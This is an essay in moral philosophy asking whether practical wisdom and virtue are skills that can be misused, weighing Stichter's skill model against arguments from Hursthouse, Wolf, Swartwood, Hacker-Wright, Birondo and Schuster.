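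Aristotle would say that the adviser is not practically wise. Later in the *Nicomachean Ethics* (VII.10), he argues that a wise person must act on what she knows, while a clever person may lack self-control. This is a reasonable view of wisdom, but it is less useful to someone who wants wisdom to be a skill, because we do not usually say that a person lacks a skill when she fails to act on an ability she has. The defender must either allow that the adviser has the skill but does not use it, or make a readiness to act part of this one skill.

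People who knowingly reject living well are rarer but raise a sharper problem. Suppose a man killed his brother by driving drunk and has decided that he does not deserve a good life. He knows which friends could help him, so they are the first he stops seeing. He turns down a job because he would love it. He is using his knowledge of what makes a life good to make his own life worse, as the poisoner uses her knowledge of health to do harm.

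We could say that he has not rejected living well, because he thinks a good life for him must include suffering for what he did. This may be true of some people in his position. But if we say it of everyone who appears to reject living well, "living well" comes to mean whatever a person most wants, and the claim that nobody aims at anything else is empty.

He is probably mistaken about what he deserves, and one might object that a wise man would not make this mistake. But the poisoner is also mistaken if she thinks an inheritance is worth a life, and we did not infer from this that she knew less about health. The man's mistake is about whether he should have a good life, and he may still know exactly what would make his life good.

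The remaining possibility is that he has lost his practical wisdom because he no longer wants to live well. On this view, nobody can misuse practical wisdom, because wise people want the right things. The range of goals that wisdom covers matters less, as the example of cleverness might suggest.

### Virtues as the moral skills

Stichter does not rely on this reply, because he denies that practical wisdom is a skill. He thinks that virtues are the skills that deal with morality, and that only they require practical wisdom. He says practical wisdom would not make someone a better torturer, because anyone who acquired it would realise that she ought not to torture people at all.

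Stichter argues that this difference does not count against his thesis, borrowing Zagzebski's reply to Wallace. She replied that a difference in value shows only that some skills are not virtues. Every virtue might still be a skill, just as every square is a rectangle even though not every rectangle is a square. Stichter says the same about practical wisdom, which virtues require and chess does not.

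Zagzebski's reply is a good answer to Wallace, who claims only that some skills lack value. But the premise of the misuse argument is that every skill can serve a bad end, and it follows that a trait that cannot serve one is not a skill. Her reply therefore works against the misuse argument only if we first weaken that premise to say that many skills can serve bad ends.

Stichter can fairly question the stronger premise, that every skill can be misused. The usual evidence for it comes from skills such as medicine and archery, and he can object that this sample leaves out moral skills, which are the ones in dispute. His opponents can reply that he has no undisputed example of a skill that nobody can misuse. Listing more skills will not settle this, so we have to ask what would make moral skills different from the others.

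### The river and the psychopath

Practical wisdom has something in common with ordinary skill. Rosalind Hursthouse, whose "mundane" account of practical wisdom Stichter discusses, imagines two people who care equally about a child being swept down a fast river. The one who is merely well-meaning jumps in at once, swims after the child and cannot keep up. The practically wise one knows how to save him, so she runs along the bank until she is well ahead of him before jumping in.

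Hursthouse also thinks that a wise person has learned from experience to understand situations accurately, for instance to tell when somebody is only "putting on a brave face". Inexperienced people with good hearts miss such things and blunder. Hursthouse accepts that some wicked people see them just as clearly as the wise do.

Stichter agrees and adds that the ability to see what people need has no moral value by itself, so having it does not make his psychopath even partly virtuous. A generous person must also judge which needs matter. She would not be generous if she gave the psychopath a weapon, however much he wanted it.

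The river example supports the same conclusion, since a thief who had dropped a stolen suitcase into the water would also do best to run ahead of it along the bank. So the parts of practical wisdom that most resemble a skill can serve a bad end. If any part cannot, it is presumably the judgement about what matters.

Stichter takes his account of this judgement from the philosopher Susan Wolf. In his later chapter on wisdom and motivation, he explains her view that the judgement rests on a single body of knowledge about what is valuable. A person cannot fully know what her safety is worth without knowing what is worth risking it for, so each virtue draws on the knowledge that the others need. Wolf adds that someone may have the knowledge a virtue requires and still lack the virtue. For example, a person may know that something is worth risking her life for and still be unwilling to risk it.

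This is a sensible claim about cowards, but it separates wisdom from goodness, which Aristotle thought came together. Suppose a blackmailer knows that his victim's marriage is worth far more than the money he is demanding, and his plan depends on this. If people can have this kind of knowledge without the corresponding virtues, it seems as open to misuse as medicine.

Stichter might answer that the blackmailer's knowledge is incomplete, because nobody who fully understood what a marriage was worth would threaten to destroy one for money. This would require knowledge of value to control what a person wants, as Socrates believed, and Wolf's remark about the coward suggests that it does not. Stichter could also say that the blackmailer has the knowledge but lacks the virtue. This is the more natural answer, and it means that something other than the knowledge in a virtue protects it from misuse.

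### The firefighter's judgement

*Wisdom as an expert skill* (Swartwood 2013) defends the view that Stichter rejects, arguing that wisdom is mainly the same kind of achievement as expert decision-making in areas such as firefighting. According to the research Swartwood relies on, experienced commanders usually recognise at once what a situation calls for and then imagine how their plan would work out. They also have to decide which of their goals, such as protecting their crew, the public and property, should come first in a particular fire.

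Stichter replies that choosing between given goals differs from asking whether they are worth having. He also doubts that anyone could acquire a general skill of living well, because people need feedback to acquire a skill. A firefighter soon learns whether the roof held, but a man who put his career before his family may not find out for thirty years whether he was right, and his children may disagree about it even then. Stichter thinks living well is too broad and vague a goal for people to tell whether they are succeeding, so they cannot reliably improve at it.

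This may be too pessimistic. People do learn from regret, and from friends who tell them unwelcome things. But even if Swartwood is right that wisdom is a skill, the skill might still be open to misuse. In a passage that Stichter quotes, Swartwood says that wise and clever people are similarly skilled at deliberation, but that a wise person can work out what promotes the right goals. Someone who can do that could presumably also work out how to obstruct them.

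John Hacker-Wright makes much the same objection to Swartwood in *Skill, Practical Wisdom, and Ethical Naturalism* (2015), but concludes that virtue is not a skill. Dougherty lists him among those who argue that virtue, unlike skill, requires practical wisdom. In *Practical Wisdom, Extended Rationality, and Human Agency* (2023), Hacker-Wright describes practical wisdom as a virtue that enables people to reflect on their lives and direct them towards virtuous ends over time.

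Stichter and Hacker-Wright agree that practical wisdom separates virtues from other skills, but disagree about whether this matters. Stichter describes virtue as skilful behaviour guided by practical wisdom. If that guidance comes from outside the skill, a psychopath could have the skill without it. If the guidance is part of the virtue, then part of the virtue is, by Stichter's own account, not a skill. Either way, Hacker-Wright's conclusion is easier to defend, at least about misuse.

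### Judgement within a profession

Birondo argues against both of them that ordinary experts judge ends too. A dying patient in great pain, who is competent to decide, asks her doctor to take her off life support. Medicine aims at health, but the doctor still has to decide what pursuing health means for this patient, and he has no technique for deciding this. Birondo infers that medicine has its own form of practical intelligence, which involves motives as well as judgement. He thinks virtue is much more like this kind of expertise than like a bare ability, and he hopes this avoids Hacker-Wright's objection.

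One of Birondo's examples is a story, which he believes is true, about the basketball player Samuel Dalembert. Before the last game of a season, a coach told Dalembert that he would earn a $50,000 bonus if he got 18 more rebounds. He had been averaging 8.6 a game, and he had all 18 by half-time. Birondo thinks this motive counts against Dalembert's expertise. It perhaps counts more heavily against how he played the rest of the season, since the last game showed what he could do when he tried.

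The bonus is also a clear example of a goal outside the skill. Birondo worries that money, status and efficiency can corrupt medicine in the same way. His richer account of expertise includes judgement and motives, as virtue does, but these concern basketball or medicine, and a person always has other aims. So even if he is right about expertise, he has not described a kind that cannot be turned to bad ends, and he does not claim to.

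Stichter suggests that experts need practical wisdom once they start to ask how their work fits into a good life. Birondo answers, in a point that also affects the no-outside-goal reply, that bad people can ask this too, because there are many conceptions of living well. A cartel hitman may have thought hard about how his work supports his mother and earns him respect. Stichter himself cites Nancy Snow's argument that mistaken ideas about the nature of women and of enslaved African Americans led to mistaken accounts of their flourishing, and that these accounts benefited the people who gave them. Evidently, thinking about life as a whole can serve bad ends if it is done badly enough.

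### Eggs and good lives

*The Skill Model* (Schuster 2023) raises a different difficulty, which concerns the standards for judging skills. A cook who is asked for a fried egg with a runny yolk and serves one with a hard yolk has failed, whoever she is. Other cooks may learn from an expert what a good egg is like, but the egg is not good because the expert made it. Schuster thinks ordinary skills in general have standards that do not depend on the performer, and that learners need these standards to discover their mistakes.

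Many virtue ethicists explain right action in terms of virtuous people. On Hursthouse's view, for example, an act is right if it is what a virtuous person would characteristically do in the circumstances. Schuster argues that these philosophers face a dilemma. If virtuous people help to make acts right, virtue is too unlike cooking for cooking to explain how virtuous people reason. If virtue is like cooking, the standards of right action do not depend on virtuous people.

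The philosopher Cheng-hung Tsai replies that the ends of ordinary skills are less fixed than this suggests. A competitive swimmer and someone who swims for therapy have different ideas of swimming well, and beating a supercomputer would be an unsuitable goal even for a chess master. Schuster answers that a chess master who lasts forty moves against the computer has shown great skill, even if he meant to win. A beginning swimmer who completes the one length he aimed for has not shown much. Schuster adds that a selfish person cannot make himself virtuous by adopting an idea of the good life that leaves out generosity.

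Schuster writes about virtue ethics, not misuse, but his dilemma can be extended to the idea that nobody can misuse a skill of living well. If the standard for living well does not depend on a person's own judgement, someone could understand it and fail to meet it on purpose, as a cook can deliberately break a yolk. The man who killed his brother seems to have done this.

If a wise woman's considered judgement instead settles what living well is for her, she cannot deliberately fail at it, because whatever she decides on reflection counts as success. A cook who called an egg good whenever she had decided to serve it could never spoil one either, but we would not admire her cooking for that. Most virtue ethicists avoid this result by tying wise judgement to human flourishing, which is not simply up to the person judging. They are probably right to do so, but then she could understand what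 flourishing is and deliberately act against it.

Schuster would prefer to keep the comparison with skill and accept that moral standards do not depend on virtuous people. On that view, a person could know those standards as well as a good cook knows eggs and use that knowledge to choose the cruellest thing to say to a friend. We would not call her kind, and the reason could not be that she lacks knowledge of the standards.
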